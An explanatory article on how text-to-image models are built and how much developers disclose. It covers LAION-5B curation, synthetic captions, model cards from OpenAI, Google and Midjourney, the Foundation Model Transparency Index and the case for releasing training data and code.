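# Transparency of training data and code in image-generation research

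## How an image generator is made and what can be disclosed about it

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces an image from a written description. Well-known examples include OpenAI's DALL-E series, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. To make such a model by machine learning, developers assemble a training dataset, a collection of images, captions and other records that can contain billions of items. A training program then processes the dataset and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model can turn a caption into a fitting picture. Anyone who has the weights and some code to run them can use the model. Recreating the model from scratch requires the dataset and the training code, which includes the programs that prepare the data and those that do the training.

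Developers differ widely in how much of this they publish. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases anything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data. Many commercial developers release none of these and offer only an online service, perhaps with a system card, which is the developer's own document on the model's training, tests and safeguards. Researchers, companies, artists and regulators disagree about whether developers should publish more. Much of the disagreement depends on how the models are made, because every stage produces something that a developer can publish or withhold.

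### From a web page to a training dataset

A photograph of green hills in Ireland, 1,867 pixels wide and 1,244 high, can illustrate the stages. It is the first entry in a partial copy of LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the German nonprofit LAION. The copy is on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

Somebody put the photograph on a web page, and Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008, recorded the page's code. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how their software then searched the archive for images with alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for screen readers and for cases where the picture fails to load. The Irish photograph has unusually good alt text, which names the mountains, the hills, the trees and the cloudy sky. Many pictures have worse alt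 text. For example, an image from a photographer's website in another extract, Hugging Face's *laion aesthetic 5.5 HQ*, has only the words "dallas wedding photographers", which are there for search engines and don't describe the picture.

LAION's software next downloaded each picture and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image. It then measured how well the text matched the picture using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28, a threshold that people at LAION chose by looking at test results, according to the dataset's announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022). The Irish photograph scored 0.32 and stayed. Filtering removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. Even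 for this dataset, one of the most open in the field, the record is incomplete. OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs on which it trained CLIP, so outsiders can see the threshold and run the filter but cannot inspect the data that shaped it.

LAION used the same CLIP numbers to try to detect illegal images. It kept pornographic and otherwise offensive material but tagged it so that users could decide for themselves whether to use it. About 3 percent of the images were tagged.

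Developers who use such a collection add their own filters. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a fully open project, gives rules exact enough to apply by hand. An image must have more than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and its file must hold at least 0.15 bytes per pixel. The Irish photograph has 2.3 million pixels, so it passes the first test, and it would pass the second if its file were at least about 350 kilobytes. Two programs then rate the images for beauty and technical quality and remove any that fall below a fixed score.

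The rules for filtering training data affect what the finished model can do. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of an extra set of rules, on brightness and aspect ratio among other things, which kept 43 percent of 1.18 billion records. A small test model trained on the reduced set did worse on three of four overall measures, and its score for writing legible text inside pictures fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers dropped the rules. The brightness limit is a plausible cause, since it would exclude white pages covered in print, but the developers tested the rules together, so the experiment cannot confirm this. An outsider who knew only the sources of the data could not have predicted an effect of this size.

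The share of data that survives curation varies greatly. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, keeps 103.8 million of 2.9 billion raw pairs, about one in 28. *Mage-Flow* (2026) keeps about 1.3 billion pairs after curation, then tightens the thresholds as training advances. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also describes tightening thresholds during training. The Irish photograph could therefore be used in the early, low-resolution stages and dropped before the last one. Models of this kind are trained on a series of datasets, so a complete disclosure would have to include which pictures went into which stage.

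LAION checked for duplicates by comparing only web addresses, so a photograph that two sites had copied could stay in the dataset twice. Its documentation acknowledges near-duplicates. Newer pipelines compare the pictures themselves. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Qwen-Image, whose developers use perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for pictures that look alike. This is partly to limit memorisation, since repeated copies make a model more likely to store a training image closely enough to reproduce it.

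The last step before training is to replace or supplement the alt text with synthetic captions, which are descriptions of the training images written by another AI model. Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues (2022), in *LAION COCO*, made 600 million of them for pictures in LAION-5B. One model proposed 40 captions for each image, two versions of CLIP picked the best, and a small language model repaired the grammar. A picture with the alt text "sheeple family" got the caption "A cartoon drawing of sheep watching TV with their babies." Human raters gave the synthetic captions an average of 3.89 out of 5, against 3.98 for captions written by people. Synthetic captions can also omit details from the alt text. A long shop listing for a sterling silver ring became "An open ring with two hearts on it", without the metal or the maker's code. One of the failed captions confidently described a man having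 a heart attack.

Developers now rely heavily on this technique. *Lens* (2026) argues that vague captions waste training effort, because the model has to resolve what the words leave open, and that detailed captions are closer to what users type. In *LLaDA-Image*, a second model compares each caption with its picture and removes captions that mention things not shown. In experiments in *i1* (2026), another fully open project, several captions per image worked better than one, especially when images were scarce. The Irish photograph's training captions may therefore have little to do with the words on the web page, and someone who has the picture and its alt text may still lack the text the model learned from.

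### Training, tuning and release

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Oppenlaender (2024), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, describes the principle: training adds noise to images step by step, and the model learns to reverse the process and restore the original. The caption guides the restoration. In the standard form, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

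$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\varepsilon,t}\left[\left\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right\|^2\right],\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

$x$ is the photograph as a list of numbers (usually a compressed version of it), and $c$ is its caption. The noise, $\varepsilon$, is a list of random numbers as long as $x$, and the step, $t$, determines how much of it is added. The mixture of picture and noise is $x_t$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost pure noise. The model's prediction of the noise is $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The double bars with the square add up the squared errors of the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, captions, noise samples and steps. After each batch of examples, the training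 program changes $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces the error. To make a new image, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts in steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Many newer systems predict a slightly different quantity, the direction from noise to picture, but use the same components.

The formula is public knowledge and reveals very little about a particular model. The dataset supplies $x$ and $c$. The training code sets the architecture behind $\varepsilon_\theta$, the noise schedule and the order of the images, and training produces $\theta$. A developer can explain the method in full and still withhold the dataset, the training code and $\theta$.

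After this main run, developers tune the model towards pictures that people like. In *JoyAI-Image*, human experts set the quality standards for a later, more select set of training images. *Lens* adds reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, a scoring system grades them against written criteria, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Human taste can also influence training much earlier, through the choice of images. LAION trained a program on people's ratings of pictures and used it to divide LAION-5B into subsets by predicted beauty. The largest subset holds 1.2 billion pairs that scored 4.5 or more; the Irish photograph scored 6.58. Ratings and grading criteria are training material too, although a list of image sources would not normally include them.

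Release is the final step, and developers who call a model "open" can release quite different materials. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes its models as open-sourced, and the items it lists are the weights of four models and a set of images with human ratings for testing.

### What each piece lets an outsider do

Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, propose eight levels of transparency for research on music generators. The lowest is an academic text. The levels above it are, in order, the raw results, access to the system itself (for instance online), its source code, the training code, statistics about the training data, the data with the code that processed it, and an account of how the developers acquired and selected the data. They call for full transparency as the goal but acknowledge that constraints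 sometimes prevent it.

The scheme can be applied to images with two additions. Weights need a separate entry because many developers publish only their weights, and captions need one because many are now synthetic. The scheme also works better as a checklist than as a series of levels, since image developers often skip levels. For example, a team can release weights without any statistics about its data, and LAION released a dataset without an image generator.

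| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper or system card | Learn the method and the claimed results, and judge whether they are plausible |
| List of sources | Find out whether a given website, archive or dataset contributed, though seldom whether a given picture did |
| Images, or their addresses | Search for a person, an artwork or illegal material; count what is common and what is rare |
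| Captions | See which words the model learned to connect with which pictures |
| Filtering code | Repeat the selection on the raw data and examine what it removed |
| Training code | Check the method in detail and, with data and enough computing power, train the model again |
| Weights | Run the model privately, adapt it, and test it for bias or memorised images without the developer's permission |
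| Running code | Put the weights to use and read the model's design |

Online access, the third of the music researchers' levels, lets outsiders test the generator's outputs for as long as the developer keeps the service running and unchanged.

Several of these items are much more useful together. A specialist who has the training code but not the data can check for errors or train on something else, but cannot trace where a particular bias came from. Without the filtering code, published data doesn't show what the developers removed. Yacine Jernite, in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), also distinguishes publishing a dataset from publishing the script that builds it. The script lets a well-funded group assemble a close match without the developer redistributing any data, but many of the people with a stake in the contents can't afford the computing. A search page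 over the data is free for visitors and lets artists or patients check whether their own picture is included, which is likely to be their main question.

### A row of LAION-5B

LAION-5B falls between those options. It is an index dataset, which lists the web addresses and captions of images but doesn't contain the images. This is the row for the Irish photograph, with the long decimals rounded.

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
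|---|---|---|
| URL | An address ending in "landscape.jpg" | Where the picture was on the web |
| TEXT | "Beautiful Ireland landscape - mountains in background …" | The alt text |
| WIDTH, HEIGHT | 1,867 and 1,244 | Size in pixels |
| similarity | 0.323 | CLIP's score for the match of text and picture |
| punsafe | 0.00005 | Estimated probability that the picture is unsafe, chiefly pornographic |
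| pwatermark | 0.085 | Estimated probability of a watermark |
| AESTHETIC_SCORE | 6.58 | Predicted beauty, an addition in this subset |

To train a model on the photograph, a developer has to download it from the original site. LAION provides a tool for this, and Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that ten machines could download the whole collection in a week.

LAION's documentation gives several reasons for distributing links instead of images. It says the collection is too large to archive the pictures, and that although LAION licenses its list for free reuse, it does not own the copyright in the images or texts. *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and explains that LAION discarded the photographs after scoring them. The documentation also presents links as a protection for the people pictured. If a host deletes an image, it automatically drops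 out of the dataset for anyone who downloads afterwards, but the deletion does not affect copies that developers have already made or models already trained on them. Links also make research harder to reproduce, since two teams that download a year apart will not get quite the same pictures.

After outside researchers reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION (2024) replaced it with a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To download the "research-safe" English part from LAION, users must now agree to share their contact details.

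### The parting of 2022

In January 2021, OpenAI published the weights of CLIP but not its training data. Oppenlaender credits those weights with a burst of progress in AI imagery, and notes that the missing data led others to try to rebuild it. That effort produced LAION's datasets, the largest of which was released on 31 March 2022.

In April 2022, OpenAI described DALL-E 2 in a paper but let people use it only through its own online service. In May, Google described Imagen in a paper but released neither the model nor a public service. Both companies cited the risk of misuse. Closed models could still be trained on open data. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, Google trained Imagen on part of LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B.

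Stable Diffusion followed in August, backed by the company Stability AI, which also sponsored LAION. According to *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model was trained on a subset of 2 billion images from LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues list the parts of this subset as the English pairs, a high-resolution selection and the pictures with high scores for beauty. Anyone could download the weights. An illustrator could also use a description or a drawing to search the pictures from which the training set was drawn, on LAION's search page. Users of DALL-E 2 had no comparable way to inspect that model.

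## What developers of image generators publish today

Four years after the release of Stable Diffusion, anyone can download the weights of many capable image generators, and some developers publish long technical reports on how they built them. Hardly any developers list the sources of their training images. This is true of companies that sell access to a closed service and of most developers that release their weights.

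### Closed services

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Its only paragraph on training data has four sentences. The first lists three kinds of source: information publicly available on the internet, information from partnerships with third parties, and information that OpenAI's users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The other three are about filtering for quality, personal information and harmful material. The paragraph contains no figures and no names of websites or suppliers. Apart from the models' names, it doesn't contain the word "image", and it could equally describe a chatbot's training data. The card also omits the architecture and the captioning method.

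This is still more than OpenAI published in April, since its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no section on training data. Neither card gives even a rough number of training images, but both cover safety tests in much more detail. For the newer models, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, sorted them into nine categories and counted how often such a picture got past every safeguard. The rate was 1.09 percent for Sunburst and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. In a note under the results, OpenAI names the statistical test it used and explains that the difference was not significant.

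Google's description of its data takes longer to find. The formal name of its Nano Banana 2 generator is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), has headings for the training dataset, the processing of the data and the architecture. Under each of them Google refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the general-purpose model on which it built the generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* has a further reference, to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. (The sentence there concerns the dataset for "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different product, so somebody probably copied it from another card.)

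The third card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), does describe the training data. Google lists six kinds of source: public datasets, material from web crawlers, commercially licensed data, data from users of its products, data that it acquires or produces in the course of business, and AI-generated data. It mentions several kinds of filtering, such as the removal of duplicates and of pornographic or violent content. It also says that the model is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of input. The card doesn't give the size of the model or the dataset.

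Cross-references of this kind let one description serve a whole family of models without some copies going out of date, but here they lead to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which takes in images but produces only text. If Google used additional images and captions to train the models derived from it to generate images, none of the three cards describes that data. DeepLearning.AI's article *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists the component that renders the image as "undisclosed".

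This practice is common at Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* refers to the same Gemini 3 Pro card, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* refers to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card. Its card for a text model released in July, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), refers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. Google's filing under EU law, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), likewise treats the Gemini 3 Pro family as one. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, now also lists a card for Nano Banana 2.1, the successor to Nano Banana 2, with the date 6 October 2026.

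Adobe discloses more about the origins of its training data, which is a selling point for customers worried about copyright. It describes the training data of its Firefly models as licensed content, such as pictures from its own agency, Adobe Stock, together with works whose copyright has expired. This tells photographers who sell through Adobe Stock that their work may have been used, but it does not identify the individual images. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5 percent of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, because contributors had been selling such pictures through the agency.

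### Open weights and technical reports

Bria, another company that sells to businesses, offers the weights of its FIBO model as a free download for non-commercial use. Its paper *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (2025) explains the architecture and the captions, which are long, structured synthetic texts with separate entries for attributes such as lighting and composition. Bria describes the training images as fully licensed but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot verify this.

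Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders worked on Stable Diffusion, publishes much less about its data. In November 2025 it released the weights of FLUX.2 [dev] for non-commercial use, along with the code to run them. Outsiders can work out the whole architecture from these, including the 32 billion weights of the main network and the language model from the French company Mistral that interprets the prompt. The model card mentions training data only when describing the filtering of pornography and known child sexual abuse material.

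Chinese developers tend to publish far more about their methods. Alibaba's August 2025 technical report on Qwen-Image states that the main network has 20 billion weights in 60 layers, describes a seven-stage filtering process, and explains that Alibaba used its own model, Qwen2.5-VL, to caption the images. It also breaks the dataset down by subject: about 55 percent of the images belong to a broad "nature" category that includes cities and food as well as landscapes, 27 percent to design, 13 percent to people and 5 percent to artificial images of rendered text. But it says only that Alibaba collected billions of images, not where they came from, so photographers cannot tell from the report whether their own pictures were used.

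Tencent's September 2025 report on HunyuanImage 3.0 follows the same pattern. The model has 80 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Tencent started with more than 10 billion raw images and kept less than 45 percent after filtering for watermarks and AI-generated pictures, among other things. The captions are in Chinese and English and vary in length. The report does not identify the websites, agencies or datasets that supplied the images. Tencent offers the weights under its own licence, which excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

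The report on Z-Image, a smaller Alibaba model from November 2025 with 6 billion weights, gives an unusually precise cost of 314,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly $630,000. It too lacks a list of data sources. These omissions are probably deliberate, since a team that can sort billions of images by subject, or count how many pass each filter, presumably has some record of which collections they came from.

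A technical report and open weights are separate decisions. ByteDance keeps the weights of its Seedream models to itself, yet its report on Seedream 4.0, also from September 2025, outlines the architecture and puts the training data at billions of image-text pairs. (A later version, Seedream 5.0 Lite, was available by February 2026, when Google used it for comparison with Nano Banana 2.)

The table sets out what developers published with each model. *LLaDA-Image* stands for the fully open projects.

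| Model | Weights | Running code | Training code | Architecture | Data size | Named sources | Captioning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | No | No | No | No | No | No; three broad kinds | No |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | No | No | No | Type only | No | No; six broad kinds | No |
| Midjourney V8 | No | No | No | No | More than 1 billion images | No | No |
| Firefly (Adobe) | No | No | No | No | No | In part: Adobe Stock | No |
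| FLUX.2 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | Yes, non-commercial | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | "Billions" of pairs | No | Yes |
| Z-Image (Alibaba) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | Yes, outside the EU, UK and South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | Under 45 percent of 10 billion or more | No | Yes |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | No | No | No | In outline | "Billions" of pairs | No | In outline |
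| LLaDA-Image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dataset published | Yes | Yes |

Developers publish training code as rarely as they name their data sources. A casual visitor to a repository can easily miss that the training code is absent, because a repository full of code for running the model looks much the same.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure disclosure with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, from December 2025. This edition has 100 questions, called indicators, and a company earns one point for each that it answers adequately in public about its flagship model. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, including data, computing power and labour; 30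 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

Each indicator comes with rules and a sample answer that would earn the point. There are no half points, and the rules can be strict. Google Cloud once announced that Midjourney had chosen it as its infrastructure provider, for instance, but according to Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* this earned nothing on the question of who supplies the computing power, because it was unclear whether the arrangement still held for the current model. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

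The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to submit a report on itself. For the six scored companies that did not, including Midjourney, they gathered the public information by hand and used an AI agent to find what they had missed. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that scores depend heavily on effort, so a low score can reflect indifference to the exercise or a policy of secrecy.

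The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and a little over 40 in 2025. The two figures measure different things, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition and made several of them stricter. For example, two indicators replaced the single one on data sources, and they require percentages by language and by type of website. The set of companies also changed. Among the four newcomers, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

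However, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, links such changes to real differences in practice, such as Meta not publishing a technical report for its flagship Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

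The index is of limited use for judging image generators. Midjourney is the only one of the 13 companies that specializes in images, and the flagship models of most of the others are language models. A score for OpenAI or Google therefore gives little information about ChatGPT Images or Nano Banana. Adobe, Black Forest Labs, Bria, ByteDance and Tencent are not in the index. Stability AI was among the four highest scorers in 2023 but was not scored in 2025.

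Two of the general findings do match the table above. First, companies that release their models' weights don't necessarily disclose much else. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but the lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average about 30. IBM, which scored 95, was the only company to describe its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and to give outside parties access to it. Second, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they made their models. Adobe and Bria, which the index does not cover, fit that pattern, perhaps because a business that will publish the pictures has more reason to ask where they came from.

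### Midjourney's twenty data items

Midjourney scored 14 points, tying with xAI for the lowest score. The researchers examined its V7 model and found no public information on any of the 20 items about training data. They also gave it no points for training code, weights or architecture.

That stopped being true within weeks. Midjourney published two documents, *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), dated 20 January, in response to a Californian law, and *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 17 March, in response to the EU AI Act. The European document covers the newer V8 models, while the Californian one describes Midjourney's models in general. The following table applies the index's rules to both. The verdicts in the last column are estimates, not new scores from the index's researchers.

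| Data item in the index | What the 2026 filings add | Has the zero been overtaken? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Methods of acquisition | Public datasets, crawling, licences, other third parties, users, human annotation, AI-generated data | Yes |
| 2. Public datasets | Midjourney uses some but names none | No |
| 3. Crawling | Crawlers respect opt-outs; their names are confidential | Half |
| 4. Data from users | Interactions with the models, but no data from other services | Yes |
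| 5. Notice to users | A mention of the privacy policy and terms of service | Arguably |
| 6. Licensed sources | Licences exist; no licensor named | No |
| 7. Payment for licences | Deals with third parties are confidential | Arguably |
| 8. New data from people | Midjourney generates and annotates some data internally | In part |
| 9–10. Instructions to data workers; their pay and protection | Nothing | No |
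| 11–12. Sources and purpose of synthetic data | Unnamed internal models; to "supplement real-world data" | Hardly |
| 13–14. Processing methods and their purpose | Removal of duplicates and of poor images, filtering for safety and privacy, sorting into categories | Largely |
| 15. Processing techniques | Nothing | No |
| 16. Size | More than 1 billion images and 1 million hours of video | In part |
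| 17. Languages | "European and non-European" | No |
| 18. Types of website | Top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net | No |
| 19–20. Outside access; enough detail to replicate the data | Nothing | No |

The filings clearly satisfy two items and nearly satisfy two more. They are most informative about kinds of data and contain almost nothing about particular datasets, suppliers or workers.

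The scoring of the seventh item is weak because a company can earn the point by explaining that its contracts forbid it to disclose what it pays. Midjourney describes its deals with third parties as confidential, so it might earn the point without disclosing anything about payment.

Midjourney gives the same reason for withholding the names of its crawlers, which suggests that other companies run at least some of them. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell specific crawlers, by name, what they may access. Midjourney writes that its crawlers follow these files, but an owner who wants to exclude Midjourney and still allow search engines doesn't know which name to list.

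The index requires dataset size to one significant digit, such as 3 billion images. On the European form, Midjourney ticked the box for more than 1 billion images, which has no upper limit, and the Californian filing gives only "billions". For text, Midjourney ticked "less than 1 billion tokens" on the European form, a token being a word or part of a word, and described the contents as text annotations and image captions. Together, these answers imply an average of less than one token per image. Midjourney may have counted most captions with the images, trained on many images without captions, or ticked the wrong box.

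## The case for releasing data and code

People want developers of image generators to publish more for two main reasons. Researchers want to repeat experiments and find out why one model beats another, and they need the training data and code to do so. Artists, people who appear in the pictures, auditors and regulators want to know what a developer used so that they can exercise or enforce legal rights. For them, a page for searching the data or a confidential inspection might be enough. Calls for "open data" often mix these requests, so a developer can refuse all of them by objecting to the publication of billions of pictures, which only some of the people asking need.

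### Telling a better method from better data

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) uses a standard definition of reproducibility, which is that an independent team can obtain the reported results with the original authors' code and data. Access to both is also useful for comparing image generators. A new model usually differs from the old one in both method and data, so when it scores higher, a reader can't tell which change caused the gain.

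Suppose a developer announces a model that scores 75 out of 100 on a test where an older model scored 60. Four training runs would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data, but the developer reports only two. The scores below are invented, and outcomes A and B are both consistent with the announcement.

| Training run | In the announcement? | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
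| Old method, old data | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| New method, old data | No | 62 | 72 |
| Old method, new data | No | 70 | 61 |
| New method, new data | Yes | 75 | 75 |

Write $S$ for the score, with the first letter for the method (old or new) and the second for the data. The total gain then splits into three parts:

$$S_{NN}-S_{OO}=\underbrace{(S_{NO}-S_{OO})}_{\text{method alone}}+\underbrace{(S_{ON}-S_{OO})}_{\text{data alone}}+\underbrace{(S_{NN}-S_{NO}-S_{ON}+S_{OO})}_{\text{combination}}$$

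In outcome A, 2 of the 15 points come from the new method, 10 from the new data and 3 from the method making better use of that data. In outcome B, the method contributes 12 points, the data 1 and the combination 2. A team deciding what to work on next should collect better data in the first case and adopt the new method in the second, but it can't tell from the two published scores which case applies.

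An outsider needs the new training code and the old data to fill in the second row, and the old training code and the new data to fill in the third. Weights don't help, since they only let outsiders confirm the 60 and the 75. The data must include the captions and the filtering rules, which can change the results greatly, as the MOSS-Image experiment showed. An outsider would also need to keep the amount of computing equal and repeat the runs, because a 2-point difference could be luck.

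The example also shows why one developer's openness is of limited use. If the older model's data and code are secret, publishing everything about the new one doesn't fill in either row. Researchers who make this argument therefore want releasing data and code to be normal practice across the field.

A developer with private data can partly solve this problem by training both methods on the same public dataset and reporting those scores as well. That would support a claim about the method, though it wouldn't explain the score of the developer's main model. The developer could also do all four runs itself, but readers would have to trust its results.

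The Princeton project *i1* responded to this problem. *i1* states that researchers need "fully open (weights, data, and code) models" to build on. The team ran more than 300 controlled experiments on method and data, which took over 700,000 hours on Google's AI chips, and used the results to train a model with 3 billion weights on public datasets alone. On five tests, it beat the best earlier fully open model by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Few outsiders could afford a programme of that size, which limits the practical value of release. But outsiders can still test a single choice on a small model and use the project's results without repeating the experiments.

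A good paper can sometimes make up for missing code. In a 2019 study cited by Hicsonmez and colleagues, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without consulting the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if at least three quarters of its claims held up. He succeeded with 63.5 percent of the papers, and with 85 percent when the original authors helped. Software can now do some of this work. *Paper2Code* (2025), a system of AI models that writes code from a paper, scored about 45 percent on a public benchmark, and AI models have become much better at programming since then. This progress could make secret training code less of an obstacle, but it would do little about secret data, because nobody can recover a billion specific images from a paper's description of them.

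Published code and data also let outsiders find mistakes that may not be apparent from a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention models trained on more data than reported, or even on the test data. Hugging Face raises a similar concern about tests that overestimate a model's performance because they resemble its training data. Outsiders have to check for this overlap with every new test, so a single assurance from the developer isn't enough.

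Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that when a company publishes a paper without code, secrecy delays competitors only a little if the paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the work, and the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. This argument is persuasive for code but less so for data, since people with their own pictures can use a well-described method without seeing the original dataset. Some researchers reject the demand for release altogether. Chris Drummond, whom Hicsonmez and colleagues cite as an opponent, argues that reproducibility isn't essential to science and that compulsory code would mean accepting papers on narrow technical criteria alone.

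### Rights over pictures that nobody can identify

One argument for release is that it would help hold developers accountable by letting people enforce rights they already have. Hugging Face gives examples from European law. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but they can't ask it to remove a photograph they don't know it has. EU copyright law lets developers copy publicly accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. An illustrator who has opted out can't tell whether a developer complied without knowing what data it used, and Hugging Face adds that this uncertainty discourages people from building better opt-out tools. Regulators who suspect discrimination also need to know what choices a developer made, from the selection of data onwards.

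For people who want their pictures removed, releasing the training data would help mostly with later models. A developer can delete a picture from the dataset before the next training run, but Hugging Face acknowledged in 2023 that removing a person's information from a trained model was an unsolved research problem.

In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) looked for public information about the data behind 54 AI systems, which they took from a database of incidents between January 2022 and March 2024. They couldn't identify the underlying model for 29 systems. The other 25, including seven image generators, scored an average of 2 points out of 10 for transparency. Three of the 25 developers gave information about personal data, and none gave information about the data's licences. The sample consists of systems that had caused public concern, so it may be less transparent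 than the field as a whole, but people are also most likely to have questions about these systems. The Open Data Institute, where most of these researchers worked, also rated 22 models in a separate index and placed 11 in its lowest category.

Worth and colleagues note that the Stanford researchers who found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B could connect the dataset with Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had disclosed the source of its training data. The researchers couldn't establish which other models had used the same dataset. Developers could have answered that question by listing the datasets they used, without releasing any images.

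Answering other questions requires more than a list, but not necessarily a public copy of everything. The last column of this table gives the estimated minimum needed for each question.

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Artist or photographer | Whether the developer used a work, and whether it did so after an opt-out | A search by picture or web address that gives the date of collection |
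| Person in a picture | Whether the dataset contains photographs of them | A search that the developer runs on request, after checking who is asking |
| Auditor | How much illegal, private or biased material there is | Supervised access to the images and captions |
| Regulator | Whether the developer obeyed the law | Confidential access to the data, licences and opt-out records |

People in pictures are the hardest case. A public page that searched by face would let a stalker collect photographs of anyone, so face search has to be restricted even if other kinds of search aren't.

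Developers of text datasets have already built tools of this kind. Hugging Face describes a search tool for ROOTS, the text collection behind the BLOOM language model, that shows short extracts with sensitive details blacked out. The full collection is available on request for particular research needs. The terms of The Stack, a dataset of computer code, require users to keep their copies up to date so that work withdrawn by programmers is removed from those copies too. Images are harder to show safely because even a thumbnail reveals most of a photograph, but a search tool could report only whether an image is in the dataset.

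A search page has two weaknesses compared with full release. Visitors can't verify that it covers the whole dataset, so someone independent would have to compare it with the training records. They can also use it only for the kinds of question the developer designed it for. Hugging Face favours direct access for researchers and journalists partly because outsiders often have different priorities from the developer and should be able to frame their own questions.

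### What conferences require

Academic conferences decide which papers to accept, so they could require authors to release the data and code needed to reproduce their results. The leading conferences for image-generation research include NeurIPS and ICLR, which cover machine learning, and CVPR, which covers computer vision. All three encourage authors to release code, but none makes it a general condition of acceptance.

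NeurIPS organisers reject any paper that lacks a completed checklist, and they publish the answers with the accepted papers. Authors must state whether they give open access to their data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. They may answer "No" if they give an acceptable reason, such as being unable to find the licence of a dataset they used. Reviewers may not reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

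A separate, stricter question on the checklist requires authors to state whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, with or without code. The organisers warn that reviewers will view a "No" unfavourably. For a new model, though, authors can meet this requirement by giving other researchers some form of access to the model, even if limited to registered users. With that access, reviewers can check the figure of 75 in the example above but not find its cause.

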